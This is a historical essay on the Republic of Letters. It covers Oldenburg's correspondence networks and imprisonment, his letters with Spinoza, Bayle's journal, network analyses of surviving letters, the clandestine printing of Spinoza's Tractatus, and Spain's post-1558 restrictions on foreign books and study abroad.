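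Oldenburg's records also helped to settle who had made a discovery first. Besides the register book, he kept a letter book with extracts from the more important letters sent and received, the original papers, and a record of discoveries in cipher, which presumably let a discoverer prove the date of a discovery without revealing it. Quarrels still occurred. In 1675 Huygens sought an English patent for a watch regulated by a spring, and Hooke, who said he had invented one years earlier, accused Oldenburg of favouring foreigners. The Society's council cleared Oldenburg. He was easy to suspect because he treated whatever members disclosed at an ordinary meeting as public unless they asked him not to. The rule was reasonable, and A. Rupert Hall thinks that Oldenburg, in following it, was sometimes indiscreet but never broke a confidence.

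The *Transactions* began on 6 March 1665, two months after the *Journal des sçavans* in Paris. *The different models of scientific journals* dates the Paris journal to 5 January. Oldenburg could now print a piece of news once instead of copying it out for each correspondent, and strangers could read it for a shilling. News, letters and books from outside London filled much of the early journal, though *Making public ahead of print* says the Society considered publishing this material a secondary activity. The *Transactions* was the only outlet for Leeuwenhoek, the draper and microscopist, and Oldenburg translated and published his first thirteen contributions.

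The journal was also a fragile business. Oldenburg owned it himself, and its sales always disappointed him. According to Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *Henry Oldenburg*, the Society took five years after his death to resume publication under the same title. None of his successors as secretary built a comparable network.

### Foreign mail and the Tower

Recipients usually paid the postage, so Oldenburg's large correspondence was expensive. The post to many foreign cities was unreliable, and some had no service. Oldenburg dealt with the poor service partly by recruiting young men in embassies, who could send letters through diplomatic channels. Even the ordinary post involved small difficulties. When Matthew Paisen wrote to Oldenburg from Hamburg in 1669, he asked how to spell Pall Mall, the street where Oldenburg lived.

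From 1666 Oldenburg told correspondents to address their letters to "Grubendol, London", an anagram of his name. These letters seem to have gone to the office of the secretary of state, which paid the postage. In return, Oldenburg passed on any foreign news they contained. The arrangement saved the Royal Society money, but it also sent scholars' letters to the officials with the most interest in reading them.

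England was then at war with the Dutch, and in June 1667 a Dutch fleet sailed into the Medway and burned English warships at anchor. Within days the government had put Oldenburg in the Tower of London. According to the Royal Society's biographical record, he was held from 20 June to 26 August on suspicion that his foreign correspondence was political. Oldenburg believed he had offended by criticizing the conduct of the war, probably in a letter that officials had seized. Marie Boas Hall considers it highly probable that the secretary of state, Lord Arlington, whose office had been paying for Oldenburg's letters, was responsible for both the arrest and the release.

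Samuel Pepys, a member of the Society, noted in his diary that Oldenburg's arrest made it very unsafe to write. Extracts in *Biography of Henry Oldenburg 1619-1677* show that John Evelyn needed an order from Arlington to visit Oldenburg and left confident that he would prove innocent. The *Transactions* stopped while Oldenburg, its editor, was in prison. The plague of 1665 had disrupted the journal less, because a few issues came out in Oxford.

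The post stayed open, and a summer's delay did little lasting damage. But Oldenburg kept very strictly to scientific matters after his release, so by frightening one well-placed person, the government had narrowed the correspondence between London and dozens of foreign cities.

### The exchange with Spinoza

Oldenburg met Benedict de Spinoza while travelling through Holland in 1661. Spinoza was not yet thirty, and Amsterdam's Jewish community had expelled him for heresy five years earlier. Their letters survive in Spinoza's *Correspondence*, and in the first Oldenburg promised to send a new book by Robert Boyle with any friend crossing the sea. Boyle and Spinoza then argued about Boyle's chemical experiments through Oldenburg and never wrote to each other directly.

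In the early years Oldenburg encouraged Spinoza to publish. Spinoza told him that he would publish his work if he could do so without breaking the law, but would otherwise keep silent rather than turn his country against him. Oldenburg was less careful about his own position. In 1665, during the war, he wrote to Spinoza, an enemy subject, that London was expecting news of another naval battle unless the Dutch fleet had gone back into port.

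No letter between them survives from the end of that year until 1675. By then Oldenburg had been imprisoned in the Tower of London, and Spinoza had published the *Tractatus Theologico-Politicus*, an attack on religious authority that Dutch officials banned. Oldenburg was cautious when the letters resumed. On 8 June 1675 he promised not to reveal a syllable of Spinoza's plans if Spinoza wanted silence, and offered to prepare the minds of "good and wise men" for his ideas. He did not post this letter. Spinoza Web's *Henry Oldenburg to Benedictus Spinoza, de* reports that a French doctor from Caen, Isaie Lebourgeois, carried it on his travels and probably delivered it by hand in The Hague.

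Six weeks later Oldenburg had learned that Spinoza was about to publish the *Ethics*, his main philosophical work. Oldenburg urged him to leave out anything that might seem to discourage religion and virtue. He was willing to accept a few copies and thought he could sell some to friends at a fair price. The Grubendol address would hardly have been suitable for this delivery. He asked Spinoza to send the books to a Dutch merchant living in London, and said there was no need to mention that he had been sent such books.

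Oldenburg never received his copies of the *Ethics*. Spinoza had gone to Amsterdam to have it printed, but a rumour about its contents had set theologians and followers of Descartes against him, and he put the book off. He asked Oldenburg instead which parts of the *Tractatus* had troubled learned readers, so that he could answer them in notes. In November Oldenburg replied that many people thought Spinoza confused God with nature, took away the authority of miracles, and hid his opinion of Jesus Christ. In a postscript he asked Spinoza to confirm that the letter had arrived. The following February Oldenburg also objected to reading the Gospel story as allegory, and he appealed to his own "liberty of philosophizing", a phrase from the *Tractatus*'s title page.

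These letters gave Spinoza a friendly account, hard to get at home, of how the *Tractatus* looked to pious foreigners who were not trying to have him prosecuted. They did little to spread his ideas, and Oldenburg wanted the most offensive passages taken out before he would help. He may have learned this caution in the Tower, though the uproar over the *Tractatus* would have been reason enough. The religious argument stayed out of the *Transactions* and became public only in 1677, when both men were dead or dying and Spinoza's friends printed his letters with his other unpublished works.

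### Bayle's monthly news of books

Pierre Bayle's *Nouvelles de la République des Lettres* began in March 1684. He had it printed in Amsterdam and wrote most of it himself for about three years, until his health failed. The *Transactions* mostly carried observations and experiments, but the *Nouvelles* was about books. Each month Bayle summarized several new ones at length, often following the author's argument step by step, and mentioned others briefly.

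A reader in Geneva could therefore find out what a book printed in London or Leipzig argued without buying it or knowing its language. Summaries were especially useful for forbidden books, because they could still circulate after customs officers seized the books themselves. The French authorities banned the *Nouvelles* too, but French readers went on getting copies.

In his preface Bayle promised to report, not judge. He also said the journal's business was learning, not religion, so scholars should put aside the names that divided them into parties. This allowed Catholics to read a Protestant refugee's journal and send him their books. It also limited what he could say in his own voice, and he kept his most provocative arguments for other works.

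Bayle could report only on books that he or his correspondents had seen. Van Miert finds no Spanish scholars in Bayle's network, and Italian scholars appear in it only through Antonio Magliabechi, the Medici librarian in Florence. If Magliabechi had stopped writing, Bayle would have lost most of his news from Italy.

### What the network studies found

Oldenburg and Magliabechi might have been unusual, or every part of the Republic of Letters might have depended on a few people like them. *Communication Now and Then* (Ureña-Carrion, Leskinen and colleagues, 2021) tried to measure which was true using correspSearch, a service at the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities that combines the records of many scholarly editions of letters. The dataset contains over 150,000 letters according to the paper's abstract, but about 135,000 according to its description of the data. The letters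 date from 1510 to 1900, so the later ones come from well after the Republic of Letters.

The researchers worked from the sender, recipient and date of each letter and ignored its contents. Two people count as connected if at least one letter between them is in the data. They divided the letters into fifty-year periods, built a network for each, and compared these networks with four modern records of communication.

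| Record | Size | Connected pairs with only one or two contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, 1510–1900 | about 135,000 letters | 71% |
| Enron company emails | about 1.1 million emails | 73% |
| Online film forum | about 1.4 million comments | 65% |
| Facebook wall posts, New Orleans | about 855,000 posts | 58% |
| Mobile phone calls, one European region | about 6.8 million calls | 15% |

In many ways the letter writers behaved like people today. Most had few contacts, and they wrote in bursts with long silences between them. Each writer also divided letters in a characteristic way, with the shares going to the first, second and third most frequent correspondents staying similar even as those people changed. Pairs who rarely wrote to each other were more likely to link separate circles than pairs who exchanged many letters, who tended to share other correspondents.

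The networks differed most in how much they depended on their best-connected members. The researchers measured this with *betweenness*, the share of the shortest chains of correspondents between every pair of people that pass through a given person. When a pair is joined by several equally short chains, each counts as a fraction. In the letter networks some people scored above 0.5, which means that more than half of the shortest chains ran through a single person. Nobody in the modern networks reached 0.08.

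This result could mean that a few people held the Republic together and that arresting one of them could cut off many others, but missing letters could also produce much the same result. For example, if an editor has collected and printed a scholar's letters with ten correspondents, those ten form 45 possible pairs. In the printed record, each pair is connected only through him, so his betweenness is 1. If 20 of the pairs also wrote to each other directly but nobody kept those letters, his true betweenness would be at most 25/45, or about 0.56. It would be lower still if any of the other 25 pairs shared another correspondent.

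Editors have mostly collected the letters of famous people, and this bias is a serious problem. Ureña-Carrion and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the differences from modern networks come from how people behaved or from which letters survive. They also used anonymized data, so their results do not identify the people in the middle. Van Miert gives two examples of how uneven the record is. Historians have mostly ignored the schoolmaster Christian Daum, although he left 5,177 letters, more than Oldenburg. The people who passed on Voltaire's huge correspondence were especially apt to discard letters by women.

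The histories of individual intermediaries are better evidence of dependence than the 0.5 figure, but that evidence is mixed. Van Miert considers the networks very resilient because they relied on academies, libraries and salons as well as individuals, and because scholars had many different employers. This seems right for the Republic as a whole, which survived Oldenburg's death without much trouble. It is less reassuring for a dissenter with one trusted contact in a foreign country, as Spinoza had in London.

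### Politeness and dissent

Historians used to describe the Republic of Letters much as its members did, as an open community that ignored rank, nation and creed. In a 1991 article, Lorraine Daston compared this ideal with the reality. She argued that scholars valued foreign opinion because a stranger had no local friends to please and seemed a more impartial judge. But to be impartial themselves, scholars had to keep their distance from their own friends, patrons and country, which was hard. Ureña-Carrion and colleagues cite her for the more practical point that scholars had to word their letters carefully because others might intercept, copy or even publish them.

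Newcomers usually needed an introduction from someone established, and a person with an odd idea and no sponsor was much less likely to be heard. Oldenburg himself probably owed his post to Boyle, his patron and occasional employer. The historian Steven Shapin has argued that gentlemen in England tended to believe a report because another gentleman vouched for it. Shells and Pebbles suggests that Oldenburg mattered because he could win trust between circles that had no such ties.

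Anne Goldgar's 1995 book *Impolite Learning* covers the generation after Oldenburg, especially the French Protestant refugees who ran many of the journals. She found that favours held this community together. Scholars hunted for books for one another, copied manuscripts, found printers and wrote letters of introduction, and expected the same in return. They often cared more about a colleague's conduct than his opinions. Good manners let Catholics and Protestants work together, but people kept the peace partly by avoiding the subjects they disagreed about most. Bayle's "innocent war" against anyone whatever was therefore more an ideal than a description of how scholars behaved. His dismissal in Rotterdam followed a bitter quarrel with Pierre Jurieu, a fellow refugee who accused him of irreligion.

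Most of the letters carried learning that was uncontroversial where they were written. The Royal Society kept theology and politics out of its meetings by policy. *The unseen world*, an essay on Leeuwenhoek, describes the first of his letters that Oldenburg printed as interesting but uncontentious, on subjects such as the structure of the bee sting. Fewer than thirty letters between Oldenburg and Spinoza survive, less than 1% of Oldenburg's correspondence, and some of those are about Boyle's chemistry.

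Yet what counted as dissent depended on where the reader lived. Rome still prohibited books that taught the motion of the earth, while astronomers in London discussed it routinely. An Englishman could therefore send a respectable letter to Bologna, in the Pope's territory, that mentioned something no printer there could safely publish as true. Marcello Malpighi, who taught medicine in Bologna and had many enemies among his colleagues, in turn sent his anatomical work to Oldenburg, and the Royal Society published it in London.

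Differences of this kind gave much less help to ideas that offended nearly everyone, as Spinoza's did. Oldenburg would discuss them in private and might have sold a few copies to friends, but he would not print them in his journal or trust them to the post. To reach more than a handful of foreign readers, Spinoza needed printers and booksellers willing to break the law.

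## Spinoza's banned treatise and the European book market

Spinoza had a publisher in Amsterdam, Jan Rieuwertsz, who would take the risk. Rieuwertsz belonged to the Mennonites, a Protestant minority, and had been in the book trade since 1644. According to van der Deijl (2025), in *Translating the New Philosophy in the Dutch Early Enlightenment (1640–1720)*, his shop was a meeting place for the city's freethinkers, and the Reformed clergy knew its reputation. Late in 1669 or early in 1670, he published Spinoza's *Tractatus Theologico-Politicus*, or *Theological-Political Treatise*, in Latin. The title page omitted the author's name and gave a fictitious publisher, Henricus Künraht of Hamburg. The Amsterdam printer Israel de Paull almost certainly printed the book, according to Spinoza Web, an online catalogue of documents about the philosopher.

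Spinoza had broken off work on the *Ethics* in 1665 to write the *Treatise*, partly to defend the freedom to say what one thinks against the clergy. He argued that people should study the Bible like any other old text. In his view, Moses had not written its first five books, which Ezra the scribe had put together many centuries after the events. He held that prophets had strong imaginations rather than special knowledge, and that supposed miracles had natural causes. He concluded that the Bible taught only moral lessons, which had no bearing on philosophy, so a state could safely let people philosophise as they liked.

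### An export trade

The Dutch Republic was probably the easiest place in Europe to get such a book printed. Van der Deijl cites estimates that 300 to 450 publishers worked there in a given year between 1650 and 1700. The historians Andrew Pettegree and Arthur der Weduwen estimate that the Dutch printed more than 360,000 editions and 300 million copies before 1700, including single-sheet items and editions now lost. About 70,000 editions survive from the seventeenth century. Dutch printers produced ten times as many books per person as the French or the Spanish.

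A country of about two million people could not absorb all of this. Large firms such as the Elzeviers in Leiden and Janssonius in Amsterdam traded Latin and French books all over Europe. Rieuwertsz's business was much smaller. He published a little over 230 editions, most of them religious or philosophical works for minorities at the edge of what the Reformed Church would tolerate. He presumably relied on other booksellers to reach foreign readers.

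Booksellers traditionally met at the Frankfurt fair, held every spring and autumn. In 1564 an Augsburg bookseller, Georg Willer, began printing a list of the new books sold there, and the city later issued its own. A scholar in Kraków could read the catalogue and ask his local bookseller to bring a title back from the fair. By the 1670s Leipzig's fair was overtaking Frankfurt's, partly because Protestant booksellers disliked dealing with the emperor's censors in Frankfurt.

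At the fairs, booksellers often swapped printed sheets, roughly one for one, and settled any difference in cash. The first edition of the *Treatise* used 31 sheets per copy, so a bookseller with 100 spare copies had 3,100 sheets to trade and might go home with 50 copies of a work twice as long. He got rid of stock he could not sell locally and had something new for his customers. Swapping also let booksellers stock unfamiliar foreign books that they would not have risked cash on.

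A printed catalogue could advertise a forbidden book to buyers, and censors could read the catalogue too. But books usually travelled unbound, as loose sheets in barrels, and a bookseller could hide a few forbidden ones among the legal ones without listing them anywhere. A customs officer who looked only at the top of the barrel would miss them.

False imprints also protected publishers. The *Treatise* carried a Hamburg address, which was believable because Hamburg was a large trading city with many booksellers. A court in Holland first had to work out where the book really came from, and it had no power over Hamburg anyway. Anyone caught selling a copy could claim that it had arrived with other foreign stock. Dutch printers used false imprints so often that experienced readers knew what sort of book to expect from Pierre Marteau of Cologne, another invented publisher. The false address thus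 gave Rieuwertsz some of the protection of publishing abroad while he stayed in Amsterdam.

### Disguises and the ban

Followers of Descartes in Utrecht made the first organised attack on the *Treatise* in the summer of 1670, presumably because they did not want people to confuse Spinoza's ideas with theirs. *Tractatus Theologico-Politicus*, a University of Utah library note on its copy of the book, dates a public condemnation by a church synod at Dordrecht to 1673. On 19 July 1674 the High Court of Holland, Zeeland and West-Friesland banned the book in a decree that also covered Hobbes's *Leviathan*, a treatise on interpreting the Bible by Spinoza's friend Lodewijk Meijer, and a collection of works by Socinians, who denied the Trinity.

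Rieuwertsz reprinted the *Treatise* twice before the ban and again after it. Others produced the English versions, and Dutch ones came out only in the 1690s.

| Printed | Language | Title page |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1669 or early 1670 | Latin | True title, "Hamburg", 1670 |
| 1672 | Latin | The same, but some copies dated 1672 |
| 1673 | Latin, in a smaller format with Meijer's book | Five versions, among them false titles for works on surgery, history and medicine |
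| 1677 or later (two printings) | Latin | True title, "Hamburg", 1670 |
| 1678 (two printings) | French | False titles such as *The Key to the Sanctuary* |
| 1683 | English, chapter on miracles only | *Miracles, No Violations of the Laws of Nature* |
| 1689 | English, complete | *A Treatise Partly Theological, and Partly Political* |
| 1693 and 1694 (rival editions) | Dutch | Invented publishers |

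In 1673 the *Treatise* appeared under false title pages. One presented it as the complete surgical works of Francisco de Villacorta, a Spanish physician, and imitated a real Lyon edition of his works. The entry *Tractatus theologico-politicus* in the Short-Title Catalogue Netherlands, the Dutch national bibliography, lists two more disguises, as the historical works of Daniel Heinsius and as a book by the physician known as Sylvius. The *Treatise* now took 22.5 sheets instead of 31, which saved paper and made it easier to hide. Bayle later wrote that the false titles were meant to fool the public and get around the magistrates' prohibitions.

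The false titles did not fool the clergy for long. Spinoza Web cites a report, written no later than 8 December 1673, in which the Leiden church council described the trick with alarm. A false title also made the book harder to sell, since anyone who wanted Spinoza had to know which dull title to ask for. The trick would have worked best when officials were in a hurry and customers had heard about it from a friend.

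The reprints of 1677 or later went back to the true title, but Rieuwertsz falsely dated them 1670 so that they appeared to be older than the ban. The false date still causes confusion. The catalogue entry *Tractatus theologico-politicus* at Marsh's Library in Dublin repeats a note that dates the book after 1677, yet also records that page 104 is misnumbered 304, which Spinoza Web lists as a mark of the first edition.

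The condemnations of the early 1670s may well have helped sales of Spinoza's *Treatise*, but nobody has the figures to show it. People learn from a public decree that a book exists and that someone in authority fears it. Critics also have to describe what they are attacking, and sometimes they quote it at length. Three of the five Latin printings, though, came before the court acted, so there was already demand. Spinoza Web suggests that the last two had more to do with Spinoza's death in 1677, the publication of his remaining works, and a shortage of copies of the small-format edition than with the ban.

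Even within the Republic, the ban took effect at different times in different places. The city council of Utrecht, which was outside the High Court's jurisdiction, formally prohibited the *Treatise* only on 4 November 1678, more than four years after the court did. This looks like Mokyr's coordination failure on a small scale, within a single refuge. But some officials acted much earlier than the decrees. Krop and Tamimi Arab (2021), in *Spinoza's Theological-Political Treatise (1670–2020)*, cite the historian Jonathan Israel's finding that public authorities confiscated copies before 1672, while Johan de Witt's relatively liberal government still held power.

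Two contemporaries disagreed about how tolerant the Dutch were. Regnerus van Mansvelt, a Cartesian professor, complained that Spinoza had made up Amsterdam's religious freedom, because the city was always taking measures against Catholics and other groups. Jean-Baptiste Stouppe, a Swiss minister, thought Spinoza had described the country accurately, and that a state which let people print Socinian books was Reformed only in name. Stouppe was serving with the French army that had invaded the Republic, so he had a motive to make the Dutch look godless. Each could point to real examples. The Dutch authorities disliked many of the books that their printers produced, but only occasionally did much about them.

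### Where the copies went

The *Treatise* reached Germany within months. Jacob Thomasius, a professor in Leipzig, attacked it in May 1670, and Johannes Musaeus of Jena followed in 1674. Philipp van Limborch, a liberal Protestant theologian in Amsterdam, warned Oliver Doiley, a clergyman at Cambridge, about the book in a letter. Friends of the Cambridge philosopher Henry More kept urging him to refute it, and he wrote his reply in 1677.

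According to van de Ven's *Printing Spinoza* (2022), the Dublin copy belonged to Edward Stillingfleet, an English churchman whose *Letter to a Deist* (1677) was the first public response to Spinoza in England. Van de Ven examined 1,246 surviving copies of Spinoza's seventeenth-century editions, including the *Treatise*, and traced their owners where possible. Bibliographers call one version of the small Latin edition, dated 1674, the "English" edition, presumably because it sold in England.

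Any figure for the number of copies is a guess. Pettegree and der Weduwen's totals imply an average of about 830 copies per Dutch edition. At that size, the five Latin printings would have produced about 4,000 copies, but the average includes handbills and schoolbooks, so it is a poor guide to a clandestine work of philosophy. According to Spinoza Web, no evidence survives of the print runs or prices of the last two of these printings.

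The readers we know about are also a skewed sample. Nearly all of them wrote against the book, because a refutation was respectable and a favourable review could end a career. Their objections varied and were sometimes acute. Lambertus van Velthuysen thought that Spinoza's view of God left no room for moral obligation and put the Bible on a level with the Qur'an. Henry More accused him of flattering rulers by giving them unlimited power to interpret divine law. Musaeus was willing to let scholars search freely for the truth but wanted the government to stop errors from spreading. Some of this was the foreign criticism that Hume valued, but these critics were defending a popular opinion.

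The book trade brought the *Treatise* far more readers than private letters did. Oldenburg's letters had brought Spinoza useful criticism but hardly any readers. People learned that the book existed from letters such as van Limborch's, which perhaps also made them want to see it. But they could get it only because Rieuwertsz had printed enough copies, in several printings, and booksellers were willing to handle them. How those copies travelled is less certain. The speed of Thomasius's attack is consistent with his having got the book through the spring fair at Leipzig, but a private order or a traveller could have brought it just as quickly.

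The French translation widened the readership again. Gabriel de Saint Glen, a French Protestant writer, probably translated it. According to Spinoza Web, the edition also included 31 of the 39 known notes that Spinoza had written to answer objections, a project he had discussed with Oldenburg in 1675. Questions raised in private letters between The Hague and London therefore helped to produce a book that French readers could buy.

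### Adriaan Koerbagh

Spinoza was very careful about who read the *Treatise*. In the preface he asked the common people not to read it, since they would only "make trouble by interpreting it perversely". In 1671 a professor told him that somebody was about to print a Dutch translation. Spinoza wrote at once to a friend and begged him to find out more and, if possible, stop the printing. He said the authorities would certainly ban the book if it came out in Dutch, and that many of his friends did not want it banned.

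Spinoza may have been thinking of Adriaan Koerbagh, a lawyer and physician he knew personally, who had died in an Amsterdam prison in 1669, a few months before the *Treatise* appeared. In 1668 Koerbagh had published *Een bloemhof*, a dictionary that explained foreign and learned words in plain Dutch, and he used its entries to express his opinions. Under *bibel* he explained that the word was just Greek for "book", and that theologians were wrong to reserve it for one particular book. He treated the Trinity, Satan and transubstantiation in a similar way.

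Koerbagh wrote in Dutch on principle. Spinoza and Descartes both praised independent thinking but kept some of their most important work in Latin. Koerbagh thought his subject concerned the entire people, so he should use the language they knew. He also complained that the Dutch wasted years learning Latin that they could have spent on the sciences. A printer in Utrecht took fright while working on Koerbagh's second, bolder book and stopped. Koerbagh fled to Culemborg, a small lordship outside Holland's jurisdiction, but then moved to Leiden, where the authorities caught him and sent him back to Amsterdam. The court sentenced him to ten years in prison, and he died within about fifteen months.

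### Did Latin protect the book?

A comparison of the two men suggests that the authorities would tolerate almost anything in Latin because so few people could read it. Spinoza published in Latin and nobody arrested him. The history of the Dutch translation supports this. In 1687 the Amsterdam publisher Jan Claesz ten Hoorn began to print one, but the Reformed Church's council made him burn the manuscript. No Dutch version appeared in print until 1693, twenty-three years after the Latin edition.

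This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, because some copies of Koerbagh's dictionary carried his name, whereas Spinoza's book was anonymous and had a false address. A better test would be a Latin book as offensive as the *Treatise* with its author's full name on the title page. Koerbagh also ridiculed doctrines entry by entry, in a reference work meant for ordinary people, and might have been in trouble whatever language he used.

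The ban of 1674 also fits the theory poorly. The court banned the *Treatise*, which was then in print only in Latin, along with Meijer's book and the Socinian collection, which were also in Latin. *Leviathan* had been on sale in Dutch for seven years before the decree, and Spinoza's book had been on sale in Latin for four. When the States of Holland banned Spinoza's posthumous works in June 1678, the works were available in both Latin and Dutch, and he had been dead for over a year.

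Publishing in Latin seems to have gained Spinoza time and milder treatment. The order of the translations is more informative than the comparison with Koerbagh. The French translation appeared first, in 1678, followed by the English and then the Dutch, although the book was written and printed in Holland and Spinoza's friends had a Dutch version ready by 1671. French was as much a language of ordinary people as Dutch, but most of those people lived abroad. Dutch publishers evidently thought it safer to sell a dangerous book to foreigners than to Dutch readers. If they were right, a refuge may protect the export of an idea better than its use at home.

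Even then, the Dutch version was still partly accessible. In *The Dutch Translation and Circulation of Spinoza's Tractatus Theologico-Politicus* (2020), van der Deijl compares a manuscript with the two printed editions and finds that they share fragments of text, which suggests that readers were passing handwritten copies around. Van de Ven identifies another version of the translation in a pious refutation of the *Treatise* that the Dordrecht merchant Willem van Blijenbergh published in 1674, the year of the ban. Anyone who bought the refutation could read parts of the *Treatise* in Dutch.

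The publishers of the 1690s knew that people who could not read Latin wanted Spinoza's treatise. The publisher of the 1694 edition, who called himself Hans Jürgen van der Weil, used his preface to complain that his rival had filled the margins with Latin terms. He wrote that these were useless to people who bought a translation because they had no Latin. The two publishers had independently decided that such readers were worth the legal risk.

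### Was the book influential?

In a 2001 book, Israel traced what he calls the Radical Enlightenment, a movement that rejected religious authority and favoured republican government, from Spinoza's circle in the 1660s to the French Revolution. Margaret Jacob, who had written about a Radical Enlightenment before him, looked instead to English sources such as John Toland and Isaac Newton. Wiep van Bunge thinks that Descartes mattered as much as Spinoza to Dutch thought, and doubts that the people involved shared a goal. According to van der Deijl, few historians now deny that Spinoza's ideas were important in the late seventeenth-century Republic. They still argue about what happened after 1720.

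Much of this dispute is about Spinoza's philosophy as a whole. Krop and Tamimi Arab describe the *Treatise* itself as largely forgotten between 1700 and 1850. Once the *Ethics* was in print, critics preferred to attack that, as the fuller statement of his views. They also think that the slow separation of church and state made the main subject of the *Treatise* seem less urgent. Their evidence comes mostly from surveys of philosophy and encyclopaedias, where an author who had learned from a banned book would not have said so. When a German translation appeared in 1787, its translator remarked that enlightened theologians by then shared many of Spinoza's ideas, which could mean that the book had been influential without getting the credit.

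A German writer reported in 1736 that people could still often get hold of a copy of the *Treatise*. But most educated Europeans probably knew Spinoza through the article in Bayle's *Dictionary*. It was by far the longest article in the work, and the French *Encyclopédie* later copied it almost word for word. Bayle said little about the *Treatise* and told his readers that it did not contain Spinoza's real opinions.

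## Spain's restrictions on foreign books and study after 1558

Spinoza's foreign readers depended on booksellers who could get his work past officials in the readers' own countries. A century before the *Treatise*, the Spanish crown had tried to stop most such traffic. Because Europe was divided, King Philip II had no power over a printer in Geneva, but he could try to keep the printer's books out of Castile, the largest of his Spanish kingdoms, and stop Castilian students from going to Geneva.

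In the late 1550s the authorities discovered a circle of Protestants in Valladolid and burned fourteen people there. The Inquisition, a church court under royal control that tried people for heresy, became much more active. The crown issued two laws about fourteen months apart, one on books and one on study abroad.

### The law on books

Philip's sister Juana, who was governing Castile in his absence, issued the first law on 7 September 1558. According to *La “impermeabilización ideológica” de Felipe II* (de Lario and García Martín, 2014), anyone who brought in a vernacular book printed outside Castile without a royal licence faced death and the loss of all their property. Printers inside Castile needed a licence from the Royal Council, the only body allowed to grant one since 1554. Owners of unpublished manuscripts on religion had to show them to the Council before sharing them. The historian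 José Ignacio Tellechea pointed out that strict enforcement would have obliged hundreds of professors and thousands of students to hand in their lecture notes.

The crown also had commercial reasons for the law. Adabi, a Mexican organisation for archives and libraries, notes that foreign books sold for less than Spanish ones. In March 1558 a royal accountant, Luis Ortiz, had complained that imported books spread heresy and drained money from the country.

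The import rule did not apply to books in Latin, the language of most foreign scholarship. The main restriction on Latin books from Lyon or Antwerp was the Inquisition's list of banned books, which it expanded in 1559. Owning a book on that list could also carry the death penalty.

De Lario and García Martín find no record that anyone was executed under the 1558 law. Sometimes officials only told an offender which formality was missing. Universities helped police books, and in 1559 Salamanca appointed a committee of its professors to censor them. In 1572 Philip ordered an inspection of every bookshop in Castile, Aragon, Catalonia and Valencia.

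In the University of Kansas' *Scholar says censorship was constant struggle during Spanish Inquisition*, Patricia Manning explains that the inspectors often lacked copies of the thick volumes that listed the banned books. Much later, border guards who could not read French let in smuggled copies of Voltaire. The authorities also gave many people licences to read prohibited books, so what a person could read depended a good deal on money and rank. The Habsburg kings themselves collected English books for the royal library at El Escorial. Saez Hidalgo (2019) studies these books in *Extravagant English books at El Escorial and Jesuit Agency*.

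### The ban on study abroad

On 20 November 1559 Philip forbade his Castilian subjects to study, teach or live at universities abroad. Those already there had four months to return. Laymen who disobeyed would lose all their property and be banished for ever. Foreign degrees would no longer be recognised in Castile, which probably worried ambitious students more than these penalties.

The exceptions were narrow:

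- Castilians could still study in Aragon, Catalonia and Valencia.
- They could study in Rome if they were there on other business, and in Naples if they or their relatives were serving the king.
- They could teach at Coimbra in Portugal for a public salary, but could not study there.
- Members of the Spanish College at Bologna could stay, although the Inquisition had tried seven of them for Lutheranism only a few years earlier.

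The law's stated reasons were that Spanish universities were losing students and that money was leaving the country. But in June Philip had written to Juana that foreign study was damaging religion and morals. Bartolomé Martinez, de Lario and García Martín all treat this letter as evidence of Philip's real motive.

The exceptions did not include Louvain, in the Low Countries, although it was a Catholic university in Philip's own territory. In 1558 a Dominican friar, Baltasar Pérez, had told the Inquisition in Seville that Louvain's teaching was sound, but that the Spaniards there met in private circles and got used to hearing heresy. He suggested bringing them all home. Before issuing the general ban, Philip ordered the Spanish students at Louvain to return and report to the Inquisition. He and his advisers evidently feared conversation between students at least as much as lectures.

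Philip extended the ban to the Crown of Aragon in 1568. Similar edicts for the Low Countries and Franche-Comté followed in 1570, but they let people study anywhere in Philip's lands and in Rome. They were also less effective. By one count, which another historian disputes, 336 students from the Low Countries studied at Orléans and 152 at Geneva between 1570 and 1600.

### Spaniards at foreign universities

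Study abroad seems to have almost stopped among Spanish scientists. Cox and Figueroa (2024) compile several counts in *The Cost of Orthodoxy*. Henry Kamen, a historian of the Inquisition, found that 25% of 228 Spanish scientific authors from the early sixteenth century had studied abroad and 11% had taught there. After 1560 the proportion was negligible. In a different sample, José María López Piñero found that about half of Spanish researchers had visited foreign universities before 1559 and almost none did so afterwards. Cox and Figueroa's own sample covers authors in every field. Among those who had attended a Spanish university, 9.3% of those who came of age before 1559 had also visited a foreign one, compared with 1.6% of those who came of age later.

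Italian university records, however, show that Spaniards continued to take degrees in Italy after the ban. Just over 400 Spaniards from outside the Spanish College took doctorates at Bologna between 1560 and 1600, or about ten a year. Only about 60 did so between 1601 and 1647, and eleven in the century and a half after that. The steepest fall therefore came about forty years after the ban. Spaniards also kept taking degrees at Pisa, which was not among the exceptions, and in 1585 Philip gave in and recognised them. Others took doctorates at Naples, and Ramis Barceló (2023) studies these graduates in *Egresados hispanos en el Colegio de Doctores de Nápoles (1584-1699)*.

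These findings are compatible because the two sets of records cover different people. The known graduates of Bologna and Pisa were mostly lawyers and clergymen, and few had careers of more than local importance. Many of the Bologna graduates came from the Crown of Aragon, which the ban did not cover until 1568. De Lario and García Martín know of no Spaniard hoping for high office who broke the law.

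Where students went mattered more for dissent than how many left. A Spaniard at Bologna studied in the Pope's territory and would not have heard a Calvinist lecture. He could have met German Protestants, who still studied there under old privileges, but he had far less contact with condemned ideas than he would have in Geneva.

### The Iberian scientists in Mokyr's sample

Only 52 of the 1,185 people in Mokyr's sample came from Spain or Portugal. Italy is a useful comparison because inquisitors were also active there from the 1540s.

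| Born | Iberian-born | Italian-born | Whole sample | Iberian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1450–1500 | 15 | 20 | 79 | 19% |
| 1500–1550 | 16 | 37 | 127 | 13% |
| 1550–1600 | 7 | 35 | 163 | 4% |
| 1600–1650 | 4 | 23 | 219 | 2% |
| 1650–1700 | 1 | 27 | 215 | 0.5% |
| 1700–1750 | 9 | 28 | 382 | 2% |

The timing fits the Spanish laws quite well. Most people born before 1540 had finished their education by 1559, while everyone born after 1550 was still a child or not yet born. Iberians make up 15% of those born before 1550 and 2% of those born later, which is too large a difference to be chance. But the individual counts are tiny, and a few more entries for people born between 1650 and 1700 would change that row completely.

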